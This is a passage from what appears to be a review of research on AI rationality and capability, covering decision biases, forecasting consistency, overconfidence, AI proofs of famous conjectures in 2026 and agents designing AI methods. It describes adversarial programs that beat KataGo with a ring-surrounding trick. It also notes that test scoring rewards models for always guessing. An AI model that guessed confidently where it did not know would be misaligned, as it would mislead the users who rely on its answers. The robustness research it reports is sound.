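Tak and colleagues then offered models choices between a sure amount and a gamble without stating any goal. The sure amounts ran from $10 to $100, and each gamble's average payoff was within 15% of the sure amount. With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3 model switched to the gamble almost exactly when its average payoff exceeded the sure amount. Without reasoning, models' choices often hardly depended on the payoffs. The reasoning model also treated a 70% chance as roughly a 70% chance and gave losses about the same weight as gains, whereas people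 typically distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily.

One question tested how the models chose when some of the odds were unknown. It offered a prize for drawing a red ball from either of two urns, each holding 50 balls. The first held 25 red and 25 black, and the second an unspecified mixture. Most of the models chose the first urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. This isn't necessarily irrational, because an agent that suspects the second urn holds fewer red balls should choose the first, and an agent that thinks red is equally likely from either urn can choose either. To show a violation of expected utility theory, the same agent would also have to prefer the first urn when the prize was for black.

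The models made a clearer mistake when setting prices. People usually demand more to sell a mug they own than they would pay to buy it, which economists call the endowment effect. All the models showed the opposite pattern. On average, the smaller Qwen3 model would pay up to $7.89 for a household object and sell the same object for as little as $5.17. A trader could sell it a mug at the first price, buy the mug back at the second, and make $2.72 each time. Nobody can exploit the human version this way, because a person who asks too much for a mug keeps it. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to ask for a fair price instead of the best one they can get.

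Emotional instructions also changed the models' choices. The smaller Qwen3 model almost never gambled when prompted to act like a frightened person, even on the best gambles tested. When prompted to act angry, it gambled more, even where the sure amount was worth more than the gamble. Tak and colleagues also added a pattern associated with an emotion directly to the network's internal activity. The effects were smaller and more gradual, and in some ways closer to how emotions affect people.

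The instruction to play a frightened person could justify some of the model's cautious choices, since frightened people avoid risk, but not all of them. In one example, the model had to choose between saving one life for certain and an action with a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. With the fear prompt, it calculated that the second action would save 3.5 lives on average, then chose to save one because a frightened person might want certainty. Caution can't justify that choice, because the second action saves at least three people whatever happens.

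### Forecasts that contradict each other

Researchers have also checked models' forecasts for contradictions. Like Andrews's measure of incoherence, the one in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, but here the bets take place in a market that sets prices by a logarithmic rule. If a model gives an event probability *p* and gives its not happening probability *q*, this profit works out at

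−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

The measure is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, the trader can guarantee about 0.010, and a forecaster fails the check at 0.01 or more. Probabilities of 99% and 11% also add up to 110%, but they let the trader guarantee about 0.057. The measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1, where the same gap in percentage points is a larger relative change in the chance of being wrong. An 11% chance of no rain implies an 89% chance of rain, and a forecast of 89% allows for 11 times as much chance of being wrong as a forecast of 99%.

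Andrews reports that models failed consistency checks to a substantial degree even when they reasoned at length. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. People's probability estimates are often inconsistent too, so these failures alone don't show that models are less consistent than people.

Training can reduce the contradictions. Andrews describes a 2025 study that rewarded a model for the accuracy of its forecasts. The forecasts then contradicted each other less on the same checks, although the training didn't reward consistency. In another study, models were poor at applying Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They became much better at it after training on the predictions of a program that followed the rule exactly. The researchers could write the rule down and have a computer apply it, so they didn't need to be good at revising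 their own probabilities.

### Confidence and guessing

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most models' estimates still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Stronger Claude models gave more accurate estimates than weaker ones, while the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

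In a second experiment, each model received a series of nine contracts, and could accept or decline each one. A contract paid $1 if the model solved a programming task and cost it $1 if it failed. With a probability *p* of success, accepting is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

on average, so a model should accept only if *p* is above one half. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that knew which half would make 50 cents per contract on average, and one that accepted everything would break even.

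Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of those it received, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. All the models remained overconfident, even after repeated failures. Yet their decisions were roughly what expected utility theory recommends for an agent that believed their estimates of success and disliked risk. Their choices were therefore largely coherent, but worse than they could have been because the estimates were too high.

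Working on a problem did not reliably correct the models' overconfidence. In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work through 499 real software problems and estimate their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering were no better at estimating their chances than the others. In the first two experiments, the researchers had switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate.

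These experiments included no human programmers. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Trent Cash and others that tested both people and models on trivia and on interpreting drawings. The models' confidence was usually at least as accurate as people's. Overconfidence may therefore be a weakness that models share with people.

The way tests score answers can encourage guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so training on such a score rewards a model for always guessing. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is one half when *c* is 1, as in the contracts, and 90% when *c* is 9. How often a model should guess therefore depends on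 how much a mistake harms the user, and the designers have to include that harm in the objective.

### Where the biases come from

Psychologists have catalogued many systematic errors in human judgement. In anchoring, for example, people who have just considered whether to spend more than 74% of a budget on something tend to spend more on it than people who haven't. Language models show many of the same biases. These biases could come from the text used to train the base model, or from the later examples that teach it to follow instructions.

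Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these two possibilities by swapping instruction data between two base models, OLMo with 7 billion parameters and T5 with 11 billion. They trained each model separately on both sets of data, three times per set with different random settings. Then they measured 32 biases by asking each question with and without the misleading element. A score of 1 meant the strongest possible bias, and −1 an equally strong effect in the opposite direction.

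Itzhak and colleagues found that models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. Random variation in training made only a small difference. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had trained on two common instruction datasets. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

The instruction data still had large effects on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, instruction training moved T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. Base models may score near zero partly because they don't reliably do the task they are given. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size as well as in their training text, so the differences between them may not all come from human writing. The comparison of Llama 2 with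 Mistral is more convincing evidence of the influence of human writing, because their architectures are much more alike.

Some biases do seem to come from the later training. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", which people did not. A model with this second bias might advise against reporting a colleague and, if the question is reversed, advise against keeping quiet. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models before and after they were tuned as chatbots and traced both biases mainly to the tuning.

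A language model can inherit an inconsistency from the people who wrote its training text, as one would expect when many of them make the same mistake. It can also acquire inconsistencies that people don't have. Both are evidence against the idea that machines are automatically more coherent than their makers, but neither limits how coherent machines can become.

### Well-known questions

Some tests of human rationality are so famous that a model has probably seen the answers. In one standard question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Many books and websites explain this, so a model that answers correctly may have worked it out or may just be repeating a common explanation.

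*Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included the test that this question comes from in a large collection covering six fields, from psychology to game theory. It found that models were highly rational overall and that larger models did better. The collection relies on established questionnaires, so the models' familiarity with them could explain some of this. Some of the questionnaires measure how much people enjoy thinking or how well they control their emotions, and a language model can give the approved answers without having either quality.

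The collection's scoring also depends on how rationality is defined. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, so Zhou and colleagues count betrayal as rational. When the game repeats indefinitely, they score groups of models by how well the group does as a whole, which favours cooperation. A model that always cooperated would look irrational in the single-round game and rational in the repeated one.

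A low bias score can also be misleading, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. They note that models tend to reproduce the most common word patterns in their training data. If the unbiased answer to a textbook question is the common one, a model can give it and still get the same problem wrong in an unfamiliar form.

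Almost all of these experiments used models that are now at least a year old, and several used small models that were never close to the best available, so current models may not make the same errors. Consistency of choice improved with size and with reasoning, so the best current models are probably more consistent than the ones in these studies. There is much less reason to expect improvement in overconfidence, since neither newer models nor reasoning models were reliably better.

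### Whether the answers express preferences

A model's answers to moral questions are especially hard to interpret. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked four models whom a self-driving car should save when it cannot save everyone. Like people, the models generally favoured saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences tended to be more uncompromising than people's.

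Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that results of this sort can depend on how the experimenter labels the options. Relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold. If a label can reverse an answer, the answer isn't good evidence of a moral view, and Andrews would count the reversal as a failure of rationality.

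Models sometimes deny having preferences. In the research for *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, some models replied that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then told them to choose anyway. In one of Tak and colleagues' examples, a Qwen3 model had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. In its written reasoning, it wavered over whether an AI can want or receive money and concluded that it should answer "indifferent", but it then answered $30. A test of the axioms would count "indifferent" as a strange preference, though here it would have been a reasonable comment on the question.

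However, Mazeika and colleagues predicted a model's choices from its internal activity as it processed each outcome separately, and did so more accurately for larger models. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option that their earlier choices had ranked highest. This suggests that the answers at least partly reflect something stable inside the model. Whether to call it a preference is partly a matter of definition, and the model's contradictions will affect people who follow its advice either way.

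## Comparisons of AI systems with the best people

Whether a machine surpasses people depends on the tasks and on which people it is compared with. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" for a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The date matters because people with better tools can do more, and without a limit on technology the experts could build a superintelligence to solve the problem.

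A system that matched an expert in every field would surpass every individual person overall, since no leading heart surgeon is also a leading tax lawyer, but it might not beat the best specialist in any field. AlphaGo beats the best Go players but can do nothing else, so Genewein and colleagues don't count it as a superintelligence. One clear win over the best people at a task refutes the performance claim as a universal rule, but it is weak evidence about other tasks.

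It is also unclear whether to compare an AI system with a person or an organisation, because anyone with enough computers can run many copies of a program. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, for a fluid with a smooth force acting on it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, roughly 10,000 agents worked on it at once for about 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year, so a large research institute is a fairer comparison than a single mathematician.

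### Points at distance 1

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2*n*. In that grid, a point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight directions. Shrinking the grid until that distance becomes 1 raises the number of pairs to about 8*n*.

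By choosing the distance well, Erdős got as many as

*n*^(1 + C/log log *n*)

pairs, for some constant C. The exponent gets closer and closer to 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of *n*, it constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

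Nine mathematicians explain the construction in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Each point of Erdős's grid corresponds to a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced this number system with larger ones, each forming a grid in many dimensions, and projected part of each grid onto the plane. Mathematicians already knew that suitable number systems existed. One new step was to let the number of dimensions grow without limit.

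People contributed very little to the search. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics, and says the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that one person ran the model, two others checked the proof, and the paper has no human co-authors. People did improve the proof afterwards, though. The model's version controlled the behaviour of many prime numbers at once, and Sawin noticed that controlling one was enough.

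Noga Alon, one of the nine, believes that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem. Thomas Bloom, another, explains that they could all have missed the answer because finding it required someone to spend serious time trying to disprove what Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know enough of a specialised theory to see that the right ones exist. Few people would have done all three. The model could use the theory and tried this approach despite the low odds of success.

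Timothy Gowers, who also contributed, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the shortest sufficient hints take *k* bits to write down, and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + *t*,

because an expert without hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. Ten bits allow about a thousand possibilities and twenty bits about a million. Gowers guesses that a few short hints would have got an expert most of the way here: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and try number systems of increasing size. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture needed many more. By his own account this is speculation, and he didn't expect AI to stay limited to proofs with short hints. He also wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended accepting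 it without hesitation.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart, and that another polynomial map can undo it.

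In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a short social media post. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he had used the company's model Fable 5. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to three numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

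Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the third coordinate of the result is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The map is easy to check but would have been very hard to find by trial and error. The mathematician Terence Tao calculated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant all have to vanish, far more conditions than the map has coefficients to adjust. He then explained the map more simply. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and if that cubic has three different roots, the same cubic comes from three such pairs, depending on which root belongs to the linear factor. But when a pair changes only slightly, it stays clear which root came from the linear factor, so neighbouring pairs never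 give the same cubic. The counterexample is a three-dimensional slice of this multiplication map, with the pairs suitably rescaled. Tao had no fully satisfying explanation for why a slice with the right shape exists. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. They note that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI with work leading to the map. The division of labour is less clear than for the unit distance problem, but people had tried and failed to settle the Jacobian conjecture for decades. The answer can be confirmed without trusting the model or its maker.

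### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero. It is equivalent to the claim that the error in a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* never grows much faster than √*x*. For example, the formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million. There are 78,498, so the error is about 130, while √*x* is 1,000.

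Alpöge released a proof on November 20, 2026, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques from a simpler setting, and he guided the search to a situation where they might apply. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof is based on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem. Stepanov's argument relied on multiplicity, or counting the same root more than once, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Claude suggested doing so by chaining together about √X copies of a known construction for a sum of X terms. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

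An expert therefore chose the direction, and the machine did much of the technical work. We can't tell how far Claude would have got alone. In August, Anthropic had reported that a research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when asked to, though it found a new result about primes. Alpöge's guidance may have made the difference, but so may a result that OpenAI announced in October. Mowshowitz's timeline begins with that result, which Claude did not have for the August attempt.

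The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after checking four things:

1. Lean's standard library, Mathlib, states the hypothesis correctly.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had tried it.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in the library.
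4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written independently in different languages, agreed on this.

Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own check of the nearly 1.5 million declarations on which the main theorems depend found no errors. People had written the statement of the hypothesis and the rules of logic, and these were enough to check a proof that nobody yet understood. The checkers' skill at number theory therefore did not limit what they could verify.

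Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but it relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. The first proof was correct but far from the simplest. By November 25 there was a version with about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original length.

### Predicting events and storms

Hardly anyone expected the Riemann proof so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected one around 2035, according to Mowshowitz. Claude did no better; when asked, it estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days.

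On more ordinary questions, machines now predict events about as well as the best people. Agence France-Presse reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a more controlled comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered the same questions between May and August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

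Metaculus usually compares forecasters by the logarithm of the probability that each gave to what happened:

100 × log(*p*/*q*).

On this scale, a lead of 20 points means giving the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the other side did, such as 61% instead of 50%. A lead of 0.26 points means a probability about 0.3% higher, such as 50.13% instead of 50%. People wrote the questions and decided how to settle them, and the bots supplied the probabilities. The contest win is weaker evidence than the tie, because luck affects who finishes first when many forecasters compete.

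Weather forecasts are even easier to score. Google DeepMind trained a model to predict the paths and strength of hurricanes. Its designers chose what it should predict and which records it should learn from, and it learned the patterns. Agence France-Presse reported in November that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared its forecasts for the 2026 season through September 6 with the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

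The official forecasters could presumably see this model's predictions before issuing their own, because the center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative definition of superintelligence, under which adding a large group of people to the system would no longer improve its results. The model may be close to that standard for storm paths, though part of one season is a small sample. The comparison also leaves out some of the forecasters' work, such as deciding when to issue a warning.

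### Superhuman systems that make simple mistakes

A program that beats the best people on average can still play badly in some positions. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to exploit KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. Their best program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could easily beat it. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, which KataGo failed to defend in time. People could learn the same trick and beat strong Go programs without a computer's help.

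Two years later, members of the same team tested three remedies: training on positions showing the trick, which KataGo's developers had already done, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still beat every version, mostly with other forms of the same trick.

On average, KataGo plays far better than any person, but its worst mistakes are ones a good amateur would avoid. The test is arguably unfair, because no human champion has faced an opponent that had practised millions of games against an exact copy of them. But a champion who lost a ring of stones in this way would probably notice the trick after a game or two. KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so it would lose the same way again.

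Language models show a milder version of this. Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, has 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. Occasional random slips would produce a drop like this, since a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, is right five times in a row 86% of the time. However, problems with seeing what was in a picture caused 73% of the errors, and more reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general.

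Scores can also depend on the software around a model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored below 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, which the organisation behind the test confirmed, but it used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%. The model can reach the higher score with suitable tools, but a user without them would get the lower one. Comparisons with people's scores should also take into account what tools the people had.

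### What successes leave out

Companies announce their models' successes much more readily than their failures. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377 results in a single OpenAI release in October 2026, while Williams counts 706. Either number is remarkable, but the models' success rate can't be calculated from either. A model that solved 400 of the 500 problems it tried would be a reliable mathematician, while one that solved 400 of 100,000 would be useful mainly to people with a lot of computing power and an easy way to check proofs.

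Problems named in advance are better evidence, because nobody could choose them after seeing which ones a model had solved. In April 2026 Bloom put the unit distance conjecture on a list of Erdős's ten top problems, in reply to people who thought AI had solved only trivial ones. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, and it solved this one a month later. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky making the same point about the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named for decades as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Without an AI proof of it, Yudkowsky wrote, one could still wonder whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it.

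Evidence of an AI system's failure can also go out of date quickly. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. The article described the August result fairly, but it would have been a poor basis for forecasting later results.

The amount of human help also varies. Torres summarises a report in *Quanta* that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The unit distance proof is therefore better evidence of what a model can do by itself, though the Riemann hypothesis is the more important problem. The Riemann proof is still relevant to the performance claim, because Alpöge was one of the people who designed and used these systems, and the proof went beyond what he or anyone else had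 managed without them.

All of these tasks can be checked reliably, since a proof is either valid or not and a storm's predicted path can be compared with its actual one. These checks make the wins convincing, but they also make the tasks unusual, because developers can use the same checks to reward models during training. Williams suggests that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding, because its ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything that can be definitely tested, which includes much of science and engineering but perhaps not planning a wedding. The two disagree less than it seems. These results are poor evidence of whether a machine would be better or worse than the best people at tasks without a clear test.

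### Recombining old concepts or forming new ones

On one reading, the mathematical results fit well with the view that models can only recombine concepts that people gave them, a limit that Lerchner called the abstraction barrier. Alon and colleagues trace the main ideas of the unit distance proof to earlier work, and specialists already knew the number systems it uses. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The Riemann proof extends an argument by Stepanov, and Tao could explain the Jacobian counterexample by multiplying polynomials, which students learn at school.

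On the other reading, finding the right combination is what people normally mean by a new idea. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, said that the unit distance proof shows models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Much of human mathematics also consists of using known tools in unexpected places. In March, Tao had said that people valued problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, and making such a connection is recombination.

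The second reading seems right about performance. If recombining human concepts is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, being restricted to recombination is not much of a limit in mathematics. It might still matter in a science where progress depends on inventing a concept like force or the gene. These results can't settle whether it does, though the Riemann proof might contain a new concept somewhere in its 17 million lines. Mathematicians will be better able to judge once they understand the argument and know whether any of the objects in it deserve their own names.

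## Studies of AI systems that design AI methods

Mathematicians disagree about whether a new combination of old ideas counts as a new idea, and the same question comes up when AI systems design other AI systems. People who think a machine inherits its designers' limits assume that those designers are people. If an AI system picks the architecture or writes the training code, a person's weaknesses can affect the result only through the choices that person still makes, or through the AI designer, which people trained.

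### Agents against the best human methods

*When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) compares methods designed by people with methods designed by agents, which are language models that can use tools and run code. The researchers collected 327 entries for human methods on six tasks. Six agents, running on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, tried every task both with and without a folder of human papers and code, which made 72 configurations. In each configuration, the agent had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit ten solutions. The only feedback was each solution's score, returned by a program.

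Agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 configurations, and eight of those were on one task, recognising emotions in text.

| Task | Best human result | Best agent result | Configurations that matched or beat people (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species in photographs (accuracy) | 93.1% | 93.6% | 1 |
| Emotions in text (F1 score) | 0.552 | 0.564 | 8 |
| Subjects of research papers (accuracy) | 78.0% | 77.1% | 0 |
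| Links between proteins (hits in the top 100) | 76.6% | 64.9% | 0 |
| Electricity transformer readings (error, lower is better) | 0.375 | 0.505 | 0 |
| Weather readings (error, lower is better) | 0.217 | 0.207 | 1 |

The agents' column overstates their ability, because it shows the best of up to 120 scored attempts at each task, and any high score is partly luck. No single agent configuration matched the best human methods across all the tasks. When Yang and colleagues ranked the results on each task, the best human methods had an average rank of 2.67, and the best agent configuration had 4.83.

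### How far the agents' methods differed from human ones

To measure originality, Yang and colleagues broke the human methods for each task into modules and listed the options that people had used for each module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ:

d(*m₁*, *m₂*) = Σ 1[*m₁* and *m₂* use different options in module *v*], summed over all modules *v*.

An agent's method is measured by its distance from the nearest human method. Suppose a bird classifier has four modules: the network it starts from, the way it crops pictures, the training objective, and the way it combines several predictions. If the agent's method matches the nearest human method in everything except the cropping, its distance is 1.

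Of the agents' methods, 96.8% lay within design spaces derived from human work. The distance was zero for 45.3% of the methods and 1 for another 28.4%. None of the 3.2% that fell outside those spaces scored in the top quarter for its task.

That figure is less informative than it seems, because the researchers added to the space any option that agents used and human methods had not, as long as it fitted an existing module. An agent that invented a much better training objective would therefore have counted as staying inside the space. It is more informative that 95.3% of the agents' choices within modules already appeared in human methods and 4.7% were new.

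We also don't know how people would score. The human methods fit the spaces automatically, because the researchers built the spaces from them. A fairer comparison would build a space from the methods published before some date and check how many later human methods fell inside it. Quite a lot might, since Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms to many small changes that add up, and only a few to breakthroughs like the transformer.

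New choices were more common in the best methods from the 10 successful configurations (12%) than overall (4.7%). This could just reflect the emotion task, which accounts for most of the successes. Differing from human methods was not enough to succeed, since one agent, MLEvolve, produced methods that differed from every human method in at least three modules 57.2% of the time and had the worst average rank of the six agents.

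The agents also explored very little. Each configuration could submit ten solutions but typically covered only three or four distinct designs. Five of the six agents could search the internet, but they looked for existing methods for their task in just 2 of 60 configurations. They seem to have relied on what they remembered from training, which would explain why their designs resembled published ones. With more computing time, or with the stronger models that have appeared since, agents might explore more widely. But stronger models won't necessarily do good work. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the group's standard for its own employees on real tasks.

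### Algorithms and learning rules found by search

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) improves programs through repeated search. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. Language models propose edits, the system runs and scores each edited program, and later proposals build on the programs that scored well.

One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The method taught in schools takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Its developers described this as the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting in 56 years.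 Anyone can check the method by multiplying out the terms.

AlphaEvolve also helped to improve the models it runs on. It made one routine in the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models, 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. This implies that the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

Another DeepMind team had a machine discover how agents should learn. In reinforcement learning, researchers normally write the learning rule by hand. A classic rule adjusts an agent's estimate V of the reward that will follow a situation *s*:

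new V(*s*) = V(*s*) + α · (*r* + γV(*s′*) − V(*s*)),

where *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s′* is the situation it is now in, α is a step size, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Researchers have spent decades refining rules like this one.

In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had replaced the formula with a neural network. The network takes in what an agent did, predicted and earned, and produces targets. Training then moves the agent's predictions and choices towards those targets. Meanwhile, an outer training process adjusts the network η to increase

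J(η) = the average reward earned by agents that learn from η.

The team ran this process on 57 Atari video games. The rule it found did better on those games than any existing rule, including the one behind MuZero. It also beat several leading methods on tasks that were not used to discover it. The agents made some predictions that nobody had assigned a meaning to, and these anticipated events such as large rewards.

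| System | What people fixed | What the system chose |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' agents | Tasks, data, score, time limit | Model, training code, ways of combining predictions |
| AlphaEvolve | Starting program, parts that may change, scoring program | New code |
| Oh and colleagues' rule | Games and their rewards, general form of the agent and the rule | The learning rule |

The results for AlphaEvolve and the learning rule show that a machine can make some design choices better than experts who had worked on them for years. Both systems could run very many trials and get a clear score for each, whereas Yang and colleagues' agents could submit only ten solutions. That difference may matter more than any general inability to depart from human ideas.

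### How much of the laboratories' work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from low single digits early in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their output, but the company suspects the true figure was lower.

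Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of automation, because nobody knows how to convert it into a speedup. Part of the difficulty is that coding is only part of the job. If coding takes a fraction *f* of someone's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

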